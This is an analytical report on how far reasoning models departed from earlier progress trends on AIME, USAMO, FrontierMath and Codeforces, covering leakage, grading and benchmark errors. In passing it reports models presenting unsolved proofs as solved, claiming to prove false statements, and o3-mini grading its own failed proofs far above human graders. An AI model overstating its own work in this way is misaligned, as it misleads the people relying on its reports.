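Suppose four successive models can solve 30%, 35%, 40% and 45% of a test without memorisation, and the last two have also memorised the answers to half of the problems they can't solve. They would score 30%, 35%, 70% and 72.5%. On a graph, this would look like a level shift of 30 points followed by a slowdown, although ability rose by five points each time.

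Chat models learned from the internet too, so leakage creates a false break in the trend only if it grew at about the time reasoning models arrived. It may well have grown then, because solutions pile up online as a test gets older and newer models usually have newer training data. Past contests are also an obvious source of problems for reinforcement learning. *MathArena* describes an indirect form of leakage, in which developers use a test's scores to choose between versions of a model without ever training on the test.

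The cleanest check is to test a model on a contest held after its release. The new contest may be harder or easier than last year's, though, so a lower score doesn't prove that the model had seen last year's problems. Rewriting known problems keeps the difficulty closer to the original, but it often keeps the solution method too. Researchers can also compare a model's scores on problems published before and after its training data ends, provided the two sets are about equally hard.

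### The AIME gain on a new paper

*MathArena* tested models on seven sets of problems from 2025, usually within hours or days of a contest. Each model tried every problem four times, and its score was the average. For contests with numerical answers, a program and a second language model both checked the results, and people reviewed any disagreements. *MathArena* flagged models released after a contest, since they could have trained on its problems. The table also includes the February 2025 Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT), a harder contest for school students.

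| Model | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 | Released before both contests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.3% | 1.7% | yes |
| GPT-4o | 11.7% | 5.8% | yes |
| o1 | 81.7% | 48.3% | yes |
| o3 | 89.2% | 77.5% | no |
| GPT-5 | 95.0% | 88.3% | no |

GPT-4o and o1 give a fair before-and-after comparison, because both were public before the papers existed. The gain from one to the other is:

AIME 2024: 74.4 − 9.3 = 65.1 points

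AIME 2025: 81.7 − 11.7 = 70.0 points

The 2024 scores come from OpenAI, which ran o1 at its maximum setting. *MathArena* ran it at medium, which if anything would lower its 2025 score. The two AIME papers contain only 30 questions in total, so chance can affect the scores. *MathArena* gives margins of ±6.9 points for o1 and ±5.7 for GPT-4o. Those margins treat four attempts at the same question as independent, which they aren't, but even margins twice as wide would be small compared with a 70-point gap.

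New exams can also contain questions similar to ones already online. The researchers searched the web and found similar versions of eight of the 30 AIME questions. One resembles a Quora post asking in what bases b the number b + 7 divides 9b + 7. Most of the eight were among the easier questions, and the researchers concluded that they didn't affect the overall results. If o1 had got all eight right on every attempt purely by recalling the online versions, its score without those eight correct answers would be 16.5 out of 30, or 55%, and its lead over GPT-4o would shrink to 43.3 percentage points.

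The raw scores also don't account for the possibility that the 2025 papers were easier. *MathArena* used human results to adjust for this, working out which scores put a student at the same percentile in both years and comparing each model's pair of scores with the resulting curve. Many models did better on AIME 2024 than the curve predicted, often by 10 to 20 points. QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model from Alibaba, was about 40 points above it. The gap was much smaller on HMMT, which is less well known and so less likely to appear in training data.

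This is good evidence that AIME 2024 leaked, though human scores are an imperfect measure of how hard an exam is for a model. GPT-5, for example, solved every algebra problem in four of the contests but only 81% of the geometry problems. An exam with more geometry might therefore lower a model's score without changing students' scores much.

| Comparison | GPT-4o | o1 | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
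| AIME 2024, as published | 9.3% | 74.4% | 65.1 |
| AIME 2024, if leakage gave o1 20 points | 9.3% | 54.4% | 45.1 |
| AIME 2025 | 11.7% | 81.7% | 70.0 |
| AIME 2025, if o1 gets no credit for the eight similar questions | 11.7% | 55.0% | 43.3 |

About two-thirds of the published gain remains even in the two pessimistic rows. The true share is probably higher, because both rows assume that leakage helped o1 but not GPT-4o. At MATH's two earlier rates, o1's published gain on AIME equals roughly 1.8 or 3.0 years of progress. Subtracting 20 points lowers that to 1.3 or 2.1 years.

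The jump also comes at the same time on unseen problems. On HMMT 2025, every model from before September 2024 scored below 10%, and then o1 reached 48.3%. No model in that comparison could have seen the problems, so leakage didn't cause the jump, though it may have made the jump look larger on older tests.

Grading errors can produce gaps of a similar size. *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge* (Ballon, Algaba and colleagues, 2026) compares two automatic graders on the same answers to olympiad-level problems. On the hardest problems, the choice of grader changed one model's score by 12 points. Such errors are less likely on AIME because every answer is a whole number.

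More recent tests show little sign of leakage. Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, describe how the MathArena project moved from school contests, on which GPT-5.5 scored 97%, to questions drawn from new research papers. They replace the questions regularly and report that models almost always score about the same on sets from before and after the models' release. On the current questions, the best model of May 2025, o4-mini, has an estimated score of 17.6%, against 80.6% for GPT-6.1 Sol. The o4-mini estimate relies on a statistical model to fill in results for questions it never attempted, but the 63-point gap is wide enough that the gain would still be large if the estimate were well off.

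### Memorised answers in Qwen models

MATH has no new edition each year, so the same subtraction isn't possible. The best evidence of leakage comes from Qwen, Alibaba's family of open models. Some Qwen models improved on standard mathematics tests even when reinforcement learning rewarded their answers at random, while Meta's Llama models gained little or nothing from the same training.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, suspected that Qwen had memorized the answers. They gave models the first 60% of each problem and let them continue. On MATH-500, a 500-problem sample of MATH, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest of the problem word for word in 54.6% of cases and gave the right answer in 53.6%, without being given the full question. The figures for a Llama model of similar size were 3.8% and 2.4%.

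| Test | Problems Qwen completed exactly from the first 60% | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% |

Qwen's drop to zero on AIME 2025 suggests that it had seen the older problems in training, since the 2025 exam came out after the Qwen2.5 models. Given the first 60% of each problem's text, neither Qwen nor Llama could complete any of the AIME 2025 problems. Given 80%, Qwen completed 16.7% of them and Llama 10%, so a short ending is sometimes easy to guess.

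Wu and colleagues then repeated the reinforcement learning on problems the model could not have memorised. A program generated long arithmetic expressions from random numbers, and the researchers trained the model on 700 of them and tested it on another 300. With correct rewards, the model improved steadily and eventually did better than the best of 16 attempts by the original model. Random rewards made training unstable and brought no reliable gain. Rewarding wrong answers instead of right ones made performance collapse.

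They trace the odd effect of random rewards to a limit in the training method that restrains changes of more than 20% in the probability of each word or symbol. If that probability is 0.85, the upper limit would be 1.02, which no probability can reach. The limit therefore only restrains decreases, so random rewards on average make an already likely symbol more likely. At a starting probability of 0.5, the limits are 0.4 and 0.6, and their effects roughly cancel. Memorised answers are made of very likely symbols, so even training with random rewards can bring them out.

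This matters for dating a jump because a model may absorb test answers in its first stage of training but give them reliably only after reinforcement learning. Recall would then look like a gain from learning to reason. However, the experiments used small open models, so they don't show how much o1 had memorised. The models also showed real improvement on the clean problems whenever the rewards were correct. For MATH, any leakage that favoured o1 would make its true gain smaller than the 1.3 years calculated from the published scores, which strengthens the case that the gain continued the earlier trend.

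### What altered problems can test

Another way to rule out recall is to change a known problem so that the memorised answer no longer fits, as MATH-Perturb and GSM-Symbolic do. *MathArena* argues that an altered problem usually needs the same reasoning as the original, so a model that has memorised the method can still do well. A low score is also hard to interpret, because the change may have made the problem harder.

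BrokenArXiv, one of the newer MathArena tests, avoids part of this difficulty by using statements that cannot be proved. The original version changed results from recent papers into plausible statements that contradicted them, which models then had to try to prove. A model that assembles something resembling a known proof will fail. When the test appeared in March 2026, models regularly claimed to have proved false statements.

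Dekoninck and colleagues report that GPT-6 Astra has since saturated that version. In August they made a harder one from claims that new papers had refuted. The model had largely stopped claiming to have proved false statements, and did so in none of its 168 responses. It recognised the statement as false in 77 of them. In the other 91, more than half, it acknowledged that it couldn't find a proof but did not recognise that the statement was false.

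### From right answers to proofs

The USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO) has the same format as the IMO, and students qualify for it through AIME and other contests. In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) began testing models on the 2025 problems within hours of their release and added newer models later. Each model wrote four solutions to every problem. All four graders had been on a national IMO team or reached the last stage of selection for one, and two of them marked each problem independently.

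Seven of the 11 models scored below 5%. The table compares some of the results with *MathArena*'s scores for final answers on AIME 2025.

| Model | AIME 2025, best setting | USAMO 2025, out of 42 | USAMO 2025, per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 86.7% | 0.9 | 2% |
| DeepSeek-R1, January version | 70.0% | 2.0 | 5% |
| QwQ-32B | 65.8% | 1.2 | 3% |
| o3 | 89.2% | 9.1 | 22% |
| DeepSeek-R1, May version | 89.2% | 12.6 | 30% |

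Leakage can't explain the wide gap between the AIME and USAMO scores, because the problems on both exams were new to the models. The full o1, released before either exam, scored 81.7% on AIME 2025, while o1-pro, a version that spends more computation on each question, earned 1.2 points out of 42 on the USAMO.

The remaining explanations are harder problems and the demand for proof, and both contributed. The stronger models earned most of their points on the two easiest problems and almost none on the other four, as you would expect if difficulty were the obstacle. But many of the errors would not have lost points on a test that graded only final answers. Models generalized from patterns in small cases without proving that they always held, and o3-mini often skipped essential steps by labeling them trivial. On one problem, QwQ correctly worked out that the answer was all even numbers but gave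 2 as its final answer, apparently because it had been trained to finish with a single number. Measuring the two effects separately would require grading the same problems once on the answer alone and once on the full proof.

Nearly all the models presented the problems as solved, and they graded each other's solutions inaccurately. O3-mini gave its own solutions an average of 19.5 points, while human graders gave them 0.9.

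Public models were still weak at proofs that summer. They scored low on the 2025 IMO even though *MathArena* let each model write 32 proofs per problem and choose the best in a knockout tournament. The top model, GPT-5, finished three points short of a bronze medal. One grader looked at some of the unselected proofs and estimated that scores would have been below 10% without the tournament.

The laboratories' special systems won gold on the same problems, but that year's exam was a poor test of progress. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) used difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the US team. The gold-medal systems solved five problems rated between 5 and 25 and missed the sixth, which was rated 50. AlphaProof had already solved a problem rated 40 in 2024, but the 2025 exam had no problem rated between 25 and 50, so the results couldn't show whether the newer systems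 could match it. No language model found the right answer to the sixth problem, let alone a proof.

By spring 2026 the gap between answers and proofs had almost closed for the best models. Dekoninck and colleagues report these scores on that year's USAMO:

- GPT-5.5 scored 98.2%.
- GPT-5.4 scored 95.2%.
- Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 74.4%.
- Claude Opus 4.6 scored 47.0%.

GPT-5.5 came out the month after the exam, so leakage is harder to rule out for its score. Claude Opus 4.6 came out the month before and still scored about ten times as much as the best model available before the 2025 exam. That comparison uses Dekoninck and colleagues' figure of just below 5% for the earlier model, but Petrov and colleagues count Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored about 25%, as already available. An easier exam might explain part of the rise, but it seems unlikely to explain a change from almost no points to almost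 all of them.

The grading was reasonably careful. Three language models marked each proof, and people then reviewed every solution. For the two geometry problems, where the proofs ran to pages of algebra, the reviewers relied on the models to find errors, so a mistake that all three missed could have gone unnoticed. The 2025 Putnam competition for undergraduates is a stricter check because its official graders marked the proofs. A DeepSeek system scored 86%, enough to place among the top three human contestants.

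Scores on proofs jumped at least six months later than scores on final answers. AIME scores rose sharply with o1 in late 2024, while USAMO scores were still close to zero in March 2025. Part of the delay may come from the marking, since a proof with one serious gap earns few points. Epoch AI thought that o3-mini and similar models already had much of what they needed for the 2025 USAMO and that small improvements might be enough.

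In the strictest recent test, the second round of a project called First Proof, ten mathematicians each supplied a problem they had solved in their own research but that had never appeared in print or online. The best system got six or seven of the ten right, according to *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026). It came from ETH Zurich and used three chatbots to check and improve ChatGPT's answers, according to *最严苛数学能力测试结果出炉* (王, 2026), a Chinese news article based on coverage in *Nature*. OpenAI's own entry, GPT-5.5 Pro, came third of four.

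Although the problems were kept secret, several systems borrowed methods from earlier work, and some passages in the solutions matched published papers word for word without citing them. Lauren Williams, a Harvard mathematician on the project, wasn't sure that the unsolved problems were the hardest, but thought they were further from the existing literature, both in subject and in the ideas their proofs required.

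## What can FrontierMath show without an earlier trend?

FrontierMath scores show how quickly models improved on new and very hard problems after the test's release, when even the best models scored under 2%. They can't show whether reasoning models sped up progress in mathematics, because the test came out two months after o1-preview. The record of later improvement is also flawed, because OpenAI's first high score was more than double what Epoch AI measured on the released model, and in 2026 Epoch found errors in 42% of the problems.

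### Unpublished problems, checkable answers

Epoch AI had dozens of mathematicians write original problems for FrontierMath and kept nearly all the problems private. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the answer is often a whole number or an exact algebraic expression, and the model's program has 30 seconds to produce it. Guessing almost never works because most answers are large or complicated, so the scores need no correction for chance.

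FrontierMath's first edition had 300 problems in Tiers 1–3. Tier 4 added 50 more in July 2025, after models had improved faster than people expected. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), by a mathematician who worked on Tier 4, recalls a feeling at launch that the original problems would be safe from AI for years and that no model would score above 5%. For Tier 4, professors and postdocs turned short research projects into problems with a single checkable answer. Epoch thought AI might take decades to solve some of them, according to a passage quoted in *AI co-mathematician* (2026), a paper on a Google research system.

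Human results give some idea of FrontierMath's difficulty. Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* reports the results of eight teams, made up of about 40 strong undergraduates and specialists, who had four and a half hours and internet access to work on 23 of the questions. OpenAI's o4-mini solved more problems than the average team, but fewer than the total solved by at least one team.

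### Two scores for o3

When FrontierMath launched in November 2024, o1-preview, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 Pro each solved less than 2% of the problems, according to The Decoder's *AI benchmark FrontierMath exposes the relativity of measuring artificial intelligence*. Six weeks later, OpenAI announced that o3 had solved just over 25%. But the released o3 solved only about 10% when Epoch tested it in April 2025. Crouse (2025) reported this result in *OpenAI’s o3*, along with a score of 15–19% for o4-mini.

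Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* gives three possible reasons for such gaps: OpenAI may have used better software around the model, allowed it more computation, or tested it on different problems. OpenAI's set had 180 problems and Epoch's had 290. The larger set can't be the whole explanation if the original problems stayed in it. A quarter of 180 is 45 problems, while a tenth of 290 is 29, and adding problems doesn't reduce the number a model can solve. Even if ten of the 45 had moved to the public samples, 35 would remain, still more than 29.

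The model had also changed. The ARC Prize Foundation had tested the earlier version of o3 on its own benchmark, and it said every released version used less computation, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower*.

Computation is probably the main reason OpenAI's and Epoch's scores differ. Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, pointed out in a comment on *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results* that OpenAI's announcement had included two scores for o3, one of at most 10% and one of at least 25%. The smaller o3-mini also had two very different scores, 32% in OpenAI's test and 11% in Epoch's. Glazer read the model's working from the high-scoring run and found it extremely long, with back-and-forth reasoning and frequent corrections of its own mistakes. He knew of no way for the public to get that performance from o3-mini.

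Even the higher scores were hard to interpret. Glazer had expected a model that scored 25% on FrontierMath to easily win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. But the post's author, a former Olympiad silver medallist, couldn't get o3-mini to solve a single recent Olympiad problem. The author suspected that many FrontierMath problems require less creativity than proofs because each problem must end in a checkable answer. However, the author used the ordinary chat version, so differences in computation may again explain part of the gap.

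The table gives scores on the first edition of FrontierMath. Epoch ran most of the tests, but OpenAI reported the Tiers 1–3 scores for GPT-5.2 Thinking and GPT-5.5 Pro, the latter in *Introducing GPT-5.5*.

| Date | Model or system | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Models tested at launch | under 2% | not yet published |
| December 2024 | o3, as announced | just over 25% | not yet published |
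| April 2025 | o3, as released | about 10% | not yet published |
| April 2025 | o4-mini | 15–19% | not yet published |
| October 2025 | GPT-5 (Tiers 1–3), GPT-5 Pro (Tier 4) | 29% | 13% |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 38% | 19% |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Thinking | 40% | not given |
| January 2026 | GPT-5.2 Pro | not given | 31% |
| Early 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 50% | 38% |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | 52% | not given |
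| May 2026 | AI co-mathematician | not given | 48% |

How the best FrontierMath score changed over time depends on which o3 score is counted. With OpenAI's figure, the best score rises by more than 23 points in six weeks and then hardly moves for most of a year, which looks like a level shift. Epoch's measurements alone show a rise from under 2% to 50% in a series of smaller steps.

Epoch also changed its own tests in November 2025, giving models ten times as many tokens (the units of text they read and write) because more models were running out. GPT-5 scored 25% under the old limit and 29% under the new one, but it had exceeded the old limit on only 3% of problems, so part of the difference was chance. The AI co-mathematician had no limit on model calls or tokens. Its 48% is a fair record of what a system could do, but it isn't directly comparable with a single model's score.

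### OpenAI's access to the problems

Epoch didn't publicly disclose OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath until the day OpenAI announced o3. *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* complained that many of the contributing mathematicians hadn't known either, although they had signed confidentiality agreements and avoided even emailing about the problems. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch replied that Epoch's contract had prevented it from naming OpenAI, and that Epoch should have negotiated harder for permission to tell contributors.

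Epoch AI explained in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that OpenAI owned the 300 problems it had commissioned and had access to the solutions to all but 50, a set that Epoch was still finalising. The held-out set was therefore unfinished when OpenAI announced its 25% score. Glazer believed the score was genuine but said Epoch couldn't vouch for it until it had run its own test.

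Besiroglu said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems, as The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* also reported. Several commenters on the dispute weren't very reassured. OpenAI could keep the promise and still use the problems to choose between versions of a model, which would also favour its models over competitors'.

Later results give little sign of such an advantage. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* compares problems whose solutions OpenAI has with problems whose solutions Epoch holds back:

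| GPT-5.4 Pro | OpenAI has the solutions | Epoch holds them back |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 problems | 42% of 53 problems |
| Tier 4 | 25% of 28 problems | 55% of 20 problems |

The ten-point gap in the first row is about 1.3 standard errors, so it could easily be due to chance. In the second row, the model did better on the problems OpenAI hadn't seen. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports the same pattern for GPT-5.2 Pro, which scored 18% on the problems OpenAI had seen and 50% on those it hadn't. The unseen problems may be easier, which would hide a small advantage from having seen the others. These models also came out a year or more after o3, so the comparison can't settle what happened in December 2024.

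### Steady progress from a start near zero

FrontierMath has no earlier trend, so its gains can't be converted into years of progress. Running GPT-3 or GPT-4 on the problems today would do little to establish that trend, because mathematicians wrote the problems to be too hard for the models of 2024, and older models would score zero or close to it.

On a test that begins near zero, steady progress can look like a sudden take-off. Suppose a model's log-odds on an invented test rise by exactly 1.5 a year, close to the rate on MATH before 2023, and the test comes out when the best score is 1%:

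| Years after launch | Log-odds | Score |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | −6.10 | 0.2% |
| 0 | −4.60 | 1.0% |
| 1 | −3.10 | 4.3% |
| 2 | −1.60 | 16.9% |
| 3 | −0.10 | 47.6% |
| 4 | 1.40 | 80.3% |

The model improves at a constant rate throughout. But its third-year gain in percentage points would have taken almost 40 years at the rate from the year before the launch. Anyone who publishes a test that current models fail will see a similar pattern in the scores if the models keep improving.

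As on AIME, the log-odds scale doesn't help much when the early scores are so near zero. On a set of 180 problems, one correct answer and three correct answers are both "under 2%", but their log-odds are −5.19 and −4.08. At MATH's earlier rate, that difference equals more than eight months of progress. A score of zero is also "under 2%", and its log-odds have no finite value.

A very hard test can also hide a real improvement. On AIME 2024, o1-preview scored 35 points more than GPT-4o, but neither reached 2% on FrontierMath. A test with slightly easier problems might have recorded the gain in September, while FrontierMath showed no clear gain until o3.

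### Errors in 42% of the problems

When Epoch AI released FrontierMath, it estimated that 7% of the problems had errors, but the real share was six times as high. In May 2026 Epoch announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and it released a corrected edition on 12 June. According to QbitAI's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), a Chinese news report, OpenAI had noticed more errors than expected while testing its models. Epoch then had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 look for suspicious problems, and mathematicians checked the problems they found.

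| | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First edition | 300 | 50 | 350 |
| Corrected | 123 | 12 | 135 |
| Removed | 5 | 7 | 12 |
| Second edition | 295 | 43 | 338 |
| Share with errors | 43% | 38% | 42% |

If a fraction e of the problems are faulty and never give credit for a right answer, a model that can really solve a fraction s of the questions will score

score = (1 − e) × s

If e is 0.42, a perfect solver scores only 58%. The next table applies this to a hypothetical model whose odds of solving a problem quadruple every year. The test's developers correct it just before the fourth year's result.

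| Year | Really solves | Published score | True log-odds | Log-odds of published score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 11.6% | −1.39 | −2.03 |
| 2 | 50% | 29.0% | 0 | −0.90 |
| 3 | 80% | 46.4% | 1.39 | −0.14 |
| 4, after correction | 94.1% | 94.1% | 2.77 | 2.77 |

The true gain is 1.39 in log-odds every year. The published scores show gains of 1.14 and 0.75, a false slowdown, and then a false jump of 2.92. Measured against the first three years, the last gain converts to about two extra years of progress, when the correct figure is zero. Percentage points distort this comparison less as long as the errors stay in place, because the errors then shrink the earlier rate and the later gain by the same proportion.

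A similar problem may have misled Epoch AI in October 2025. Its *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) examined how many problems in Tiers 1–3 models could solve with repeated attempts. GPT-5 solved 46% at least once in 32 runs. Going from one run to two added 5.4 points, but going from 16 to 32 added only 1.5. All the models Epoch had tested had together solved 57%, and Epoch guessed that this total would level off below 70% with more attempts. After allowing for errors in 10% of problems, it attributed most of the remainder to the models' limits. But extra attempts don't help with a wrong answer key either, so the faulty problems probably explain much of the levelling off.

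The correction also means that scores from before and after June 2026 cannot be compared directly. GPT-5.5 Pro scored 52.4% on the old Tiers 1–3 in April. Two months later, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported 87% for Claude Fable 5 on the new edition, and noted that all models' scores had risen while their rankings stayed similar.

GPT-5.5 Pro's old score of 52.4% can be roughly converted to the new scale. If none of the faulty problems gave credit for a right answer, the highest possible old score was 57%, and the model's score converts to 91%. That is probably too high, since it would mean that by October 2025 the models had together solved nearly every sound problem. If a third of the faulty problems did give credit for a right answer, the highest possible old score was 72%, and the model's score converts to 73%. On either assumption, most of the apparent 35-point gain from GPT-5.5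 Pro to Fable 5 comes from the corrections. Testing one model on both editions would give a better measure than this estimate.

Using AI to find the errors could have introduced a small bias. A model is more likely to flag an answer key that disagrees with its answer than one that contains the same mistake, so the review may have missed errors that raise models' scores. But this bias is unlikely to explain much of the rise, because mathematicians checked the problems the models had flagged.

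### The last problem in Tier 4

Claude Fable 5 also scored 88% on the corrected Tier 4, and in September OpenAI reported 97.6% for GPT-6 Astra. The score excludes the two public problems out of 43, so Astra missed one of 41. Small changes in test setup now affect scores as much as differences between models do. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, found that OpenAI's announcement first listed Anthropic's Fable 5.1 at 87.8%, then 78%, then 83%, which is 36, 32 and 34 problems solved. OpenAI said that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points from run to run.

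On 12 September, QbitAI reported that Astra had solved the only Tier 4 problem no model had solved before, and that Epoch AI had declared the tier saturated. Epoch's *AI in math*, an index of its work on the subject, lists no post about the solution up to 18 September. But a later result supports QbitAI's main claim. LLM Reference's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, which takes the figure from Epoch's data, lists a score of 100% for GPT-6.1 Sol on 29 September. That model must have solved all 41 private problems in a single evaluation.

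Some of those solutions may not involve the research the problem writers had in mind. GPT-5.4 Pro seems to have solved one Tier 4 problem by finding a 2011 preprint that the problem's author didn't know about, which let it skip much of the work. Jay Pantone, who wrote several of the problems, noted that earlier models had solved two of his with numerical shortcuts he hadn't intended. But according to QbitAI, he found Astra's solution to the last problem fairly close to his own.

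Fourteen months after its release, Tier 4 had almost no room left to measure progress, and Epoch had already introduced a harder test. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) presents 68 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős that nobody had solved as of August 2026. A model must prove or disprove each one in Lean, with a budget of $300 per problem. Astra solved two, or 3%, and the other four models solved none. Further attempts with larger budgets and varied set-ups raised Astra's total to five, at a cost of more than $220,000. Like FrontierMath at its launch, the new test starts with a best score near zero and no earlier trend.

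## How far did competitive programming ratings depart from their earlier path?

In programming contests, o1 brought general-purpose models roughly to the level that specialised systems had already reached, and o3 went well past it three months later. o1's gain equals about two years of progress when measured against earlier chat models, but none when measured against AlphaCode, a Google DeepMind system built for these contests. Based on the published figures, o3 was between one and five years ahead. The range is wide mostly because Google DeepMind never published one of the ratings needed for the estimate.

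### What a gap in ratings means

Codeforces rates its contestants with a version of the Elo system from chess. The chance that contestant A finishes ahead of contestant B depends only on the gap between their ratings:

chance = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating) ÷ 400))

A 200-point lead gives the higher-rated contestant a 76% chance of beating the other, and a 400-point lead gives 91%. Codeforces founder Mike Mirzayanov rounds these to 0.75 and 0.9 in *Open Codeforces Rating System* (2015). Every extra 400 points multiplies the odds by ten, so ratings are already on a log-odds scale and, unlike percentages, don't need to be converted to one.

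The rating scale has no maximum, because a contestant who keeps beating the top player can always move further ahead. Chess uses the same kind of scale, and notes from the University at Buffalo put chess programs above 3600. But a contestant's rating can't be estimated unless opponents sometimes win. If a model finished first in every contest, a higher rating would always fit its results better. Human contests therefore can't measure a model's skill much beyond that of the best people.

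Codeforces restricts the use of AI in live contests, so researchers usually simulate past ones, as OpenAI did. They work out where the model's score would have placed it among the human entrants, and find the rating that best fits that place. Quan, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *CodeElo*, choose the rating r that satisfies

m = Σ 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((r − rᵢ) ÷ 400))

where m is the model's place and the sum runs over the human entrants' ratings rᵢ. If a model came 25th against 100 people who all had ratings of 1500, its own rating would be 1691.

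Researchers choose some of the inputs to this calculation. Contestants lose points for slow answers, but a model has no natural speed. OpenAI gave o3 the median score of the people who had solved the same problem after the same number of failed attempts. Quan and colleagues assumed that every model answered within the first minute. The choice of contests matters even more. In Quan and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o was rated 1149 in Division 4, the easiest contests, and 507 in Division 2.

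A rating from a single contest is also very noisy. Quan and colleagues found that most models' ratings had a standard deviation of 300 to 500 points from one contest to the next. Averaging over 54 contests reduced this to about 50. OpenAI used 12 contests, so if its models' ratings varied as much, each average has a standard error of roughly 90 to 140 points.

### The record from AlphaCode to o3

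DeepMind announced AlphaCode in February 2022. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022) reports simulated results in ten Codeforces contests, where the system finished on average in the top 54.3% of entrants. Its results ranged from the top 21% to the top 74%. *Programming Is Hard -- Or at Least It Used to Be* (2022) reports that the researchers estimated its rating at 1238, within the top 28% of users who had entered a contest in the previous six months.

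AlphaCode 2 followed on 6 December 2023. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaCode 2 Technical Report* (2023), the system generated up to a million programs per problem and discarded about 95% of them, mostly because they failed the example test in the problem statement. It grouped the rest by how they behaved on new inputs, and a second model picked the most promising program from each of the ten largest groups. The system solved 43% of 77 problems, compared with 25% for the original AlphaCode, and did better than an estimated 85% of entrants. The report doesn't convert this percentile into a rating.

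General chat models were far behind. OpenAI gave GPT-4 a rating of 392, but its method probably made that number too low. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI simulated each of ten contests 100 times, with ten attempts per problem, and averaged the resulting ratings. The model solved nothing in about half of the simulations, and each of those counted as a rating of zero. If that share held for GPT-4 itself, its other simulations averaged about 784.

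| System | Date | Codeforces rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaCode | February 2022 | 1238 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 392 |
| AlphaCode 2 | December 2023 | not given; above 85% of entrants |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 808 |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | 1258 |
| o1 | September 2024 | 1673 |
| o1-ioi, with its full selection procedure | September 2024 | 2214 |
| o3 | December 2024 | 2724 |

*Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* reports the ratings for GPT-4o and later models. o1-ioi is the version of o1 that OpenAI tuned for the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI). Its rating is dated to the contest, and o3's to OpenAI's announcement.

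### Two baselines, two answers

AlphaCode 2's 85th-percentile result must be converted to a rating before it can be used in a baseline. OpenAI placed Codeforces ratings of 1258 and 1673 at the 62nd and 89th percentiles, and a straight line between them puts the 85th at about 1600. However, Google DeepMind placed AlphaCode 2 between the Expert and Candidate Master tiers, which meet at a rating of 1900.

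AlphaCode 2's true rating is probably above 1600, because its percentile compares it with people who entered particular contests, and they seem to be a stronger group than recent users as a whole. The original AlphaCode beat fewer than half of the entrants it faced, yet its rating put it in the top 28% of recent users.

AlphaCode and AlphaCode 2 are 22 months apart. The specialised record therefore rose by about 198 points a year if AlphaCode 2 stood at 1600, and by 362 a year if it stood at 1900. On the higher figure, o3's gain converts as follows:

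(2724 − 1900) ÷ 362 − 1.04 = 1.2 years

For general models, only GPT-4 had a published rating by the end of 2023, so the pre-o1 baseline has to serve. From GPT-4 to GPT-4o the rating rose by 416 points in 14 months, or 357 a year, and o1's gain is

(1673 − 808) ÷ 357 − 0.33 = 2.1 years

| Baseline | o1 | o1-ioi | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialised systems, AlphaCode 2 at 1600 | −0.4 years | 2.3 years | 4.6 years |
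| Specialised systems, AlphaCode 2 at 1900 | no record | 0.1 years | 1.2 years |
| General models, GPT-4 at 392 | 2.1 years | not a general model | 4.8 years |
| General models, GPT-4 at 600 (for illustration) | 4.5 years | not a general model | 10.1 years |

o1 was a large gain over earlier general models but hardly any gain over the best earlier system, AlphaCode 2, which had already reached a similar rating by brute force. AlphaCode 2 generated a million programs per problem and chose among them, which put it some 800 to 1,100 points above GPT-4o. Reasoning training let a general model reach a similar rating without most of that search.

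The specialised baseline is the right one for tracking the highest rating any system had reached. The general models are a better baseline for what programmers could actually use, because Google DeepMind described AlphaCode 2 as too costly to operate at scale. Comparing o1 with AlphaCode 2 is also a little unfair to o1, because OpenAI tested o1 on harder contests, and most models in *CodeElo* got lower ratings in harder divisions.

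The closest successor to AlphaCode 2 is o1-ioi, which also generated thousands of programs and used an elaborate procedure to choose among them. Its gain over the earlier trend is between 0.1 and 2.3 years, and the lower end would mean that specialised systems stayed on trend.

o3 is harder to fit into the earlier trend. Extended to December 2024, the specialised baselines reach about 1810 or 2280, and o3 was at least 440 points above both. A contestant with that lead would finish ahead more than nine times out of ten, and the lead is several times the likely error in OpenAI's ratings. With only two earlier records this falls short of proof, but o3 is a much better candidate for a trend break than o1.

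The general baseline is the less reliable of the two because it depends on GPT-4's rating of 392. If OpenAI's later method had put GPT-4 at 600, the earlier rate would halve and the gains in the table would roughly double.

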